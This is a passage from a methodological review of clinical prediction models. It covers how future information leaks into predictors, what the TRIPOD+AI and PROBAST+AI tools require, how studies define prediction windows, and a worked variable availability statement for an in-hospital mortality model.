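| Group replaced | AUROC after replacement |
|---|---|
| Drugs from earlier stays | 0.787 |
| Drugs in the current stay | 0.774 |
| Locations in the hospital | 0.772 |
| Laboratory results | 0.768 |
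| Vital signs | 0.766 |

The largest gain came from drugs that patients had received before the current stay, which were not future information. The live system had to combine two databases to cover the previous 90 days because the research database lagged. Part of the difference therefore reflects missing live data. The live system also failed to run on 10 of the 356 days. Of the 46 stays in which the live and later scores differed by at least 0.5, 41 included many days without a live score.

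This model was carefully built and already made daily predictions, so its small loss is weak evidence of how models that use discharge codes or whole-stay summaries would fare. A silent run also takes time, and after a year and 188 infections the interval was still too wide to exclude a fall of 0.05. Nor can a silent run show that a model works before clinicians suspect the condition, since the live data also include their orders.

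### What reporting and appraisal tools require

Readers of a published study can seldom run these tests, so they depend on what the authors report. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) gives a 27-item checklist for reporting prediction studies. Authors should describe the model's intended use in the care pathway, define the outcome and its time horizon, and say how and when they measured each predictor. Developers should also explain how users should handle missing or unavailable inputs.

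"When measured" corresponds to the event time. Researchers who use the invented patient's second lactate could truthfully report that nurses drew the blood at hour 23, and no item in the main checklist requires them to add that the result arrived at hour 25. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist is for reporting and does not assess quality.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions, 16 on how researchers developed a model and 18 on how they evaluated it. In both parts, assessors must judge whether the predictors were available when the model was intended to be used, which is close to the availability rule. They must also judge whether researchers assessed the predictors without knowing the outcome, and whether the interval between predictors and outcome was appropriate.

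The term "leakage" could confuse assessors. The evaluation part has a separate question about data leakage, but Moons and colleagues define leakage as the accidental use of development data in the evaluation. If patients are split cleanly, a model that uses the highest lactate of the whole stay can pass that question, but it should fail the question on availability.

Assessors also need studies to report enough information to answer these questions. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a 2026 review, used the older version of PROBAST because many of the studies predated the new one and did not report safeguards against leakage. The review judged that a full assessment with the new tool would mostly have recorded missing information rather than demonstrated bias. The review of catheter infection models could go further because its studies reported how long infected and uninfected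 patients had their catheters.

*Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) offers a tool for scoring how completely studies follow the checklist. The timing in a high-scoring study would be easier to judge, but it could still be wrong.

### How often studies state their time windows

In *Assessment of prediction tasks and time window selection in temporal modeling*, Pungitore and Subbian reviewed 92 studies that used neural networks on sequences of health record data.

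| Finding | Studies, of 92 |
|---|---|
| Gave no window lengths | 12 |
| Used a single set of window lengths | 57 |
| Compared several window lengths | 23 |
| Properly reported both the length and type of the prediction window | 51 |
| Left the meaning of "prediction window" unclear | 15 |
| Did not properly report the outcome and how often predictions were updated | 20 |

Studies need to state which type of window they mean because researchers use "prediction window" in two senses. In 21 studies it meant a gap before the outcome starts to count, in 48 it meant the period in which the outcome counts, and eight used both. Suppose a patient dies at hour 100, and a study makes its prediction at hour 24 and reports a "72-hour prediction window". If the window is a gap, the outcome counts from hour 96 and she is a case. If it is the period in which the outcome counts, counting stops at hour 96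 and she is a control.

The choice of window also affects performance. AUROC fell in all 14 studies that lengthened the gap and reported AUROC. Lengthening the horizon raised AUROC in two studies and lowered it in two. Readers therefore cannot compare two AUROCs without knowing which kind of window each study used.

Pungitore and Subbian excluded models that summarised the record into fixed columns, which are the models most exposed to whole-record aggregation. Their counts may therefore make the wider literature look better than it is.

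*Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* found that most of the ten studies it reviewed did not explicitly declare time zero or a gap. Only one, a sepsis study, reported following TRIPOD, the forerunner of the current checklist. The review describes that study's outcome as sepsis within the first 24 hours, yet reports that predictors from 48 hours worked better than those from 24. The reviewers attribute this to additional physiological signal. If both descriptions are accurate, the better model used data from the second day to predict whether sepsis had occurred on the first.

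### A variable availability statement

A variable availability statement lists each predictor with its source and the assumption about when staff could read it. In a published paper, it applies Ramadan and colleagues' advice to rely on when the record system stored each entry. The statement below is for a model that predicts, 24 hours after admission and with no gap, whether a patient will die before discharge. It includes the invented patient's values.

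| Predictor | Source | Entries used | Timing assumption | Her value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest lactate | laboratory table | results filed by hour 24 | none, as the table stores filing times | 1.8 mmol/L |
| Number of lactate results | laboratory table | results filed by hour 24 | none, as the table stores filing times | 1 |
| Any vasopressor so far | drug administration records | doses given by hour 23 | nurses record each dose within an hour | no |
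| Hours since admission | admissions table | admission time | staff register patients on arrival | 24 |
| Diagnoses from earlier stays | final code lists | stays that ended at least 14 days before the prediction | coding takes at most 14 days | no earlier stay |
| Diagnoses from this stay | final code list | none | codes arrive after discharge | not used |

A reader can challenge each assumption separately. A one-hour recording delay may be reasonable for vasopressors but too short for routine nursing observations. At Michigan, Ötles and colleagues allowed up to eight hours, the length of a nursing shift, for staff to record non-urgent information. If a reader doubts the one-hour delay, the developers can repeat the analysis with an eight-hour delay and report how much the AUROC changes.

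A statement about the timing of a model's predictors can be wrong even when its authors are honest. Uddin and colleagues, for example, overlooked a length-of-stay feature. The statement is more convincing if the program that builds the predictors also outputs the latest availability time for each row, and if the authors report whether the predictors stayed the same when they altered entries from after the prediction time.

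For a model with thousands of predictors, the timing statement needs one row per group of predictors rather than one per predictor. Ötles and colleagues sorted their 8,070 predictors into 11 groups to compare the two years, and a statement with 11 rows would fit on a page. The largest difference arose in drugs from earlier stays, where the live system combined two databases, and the row for that group would have to name both.
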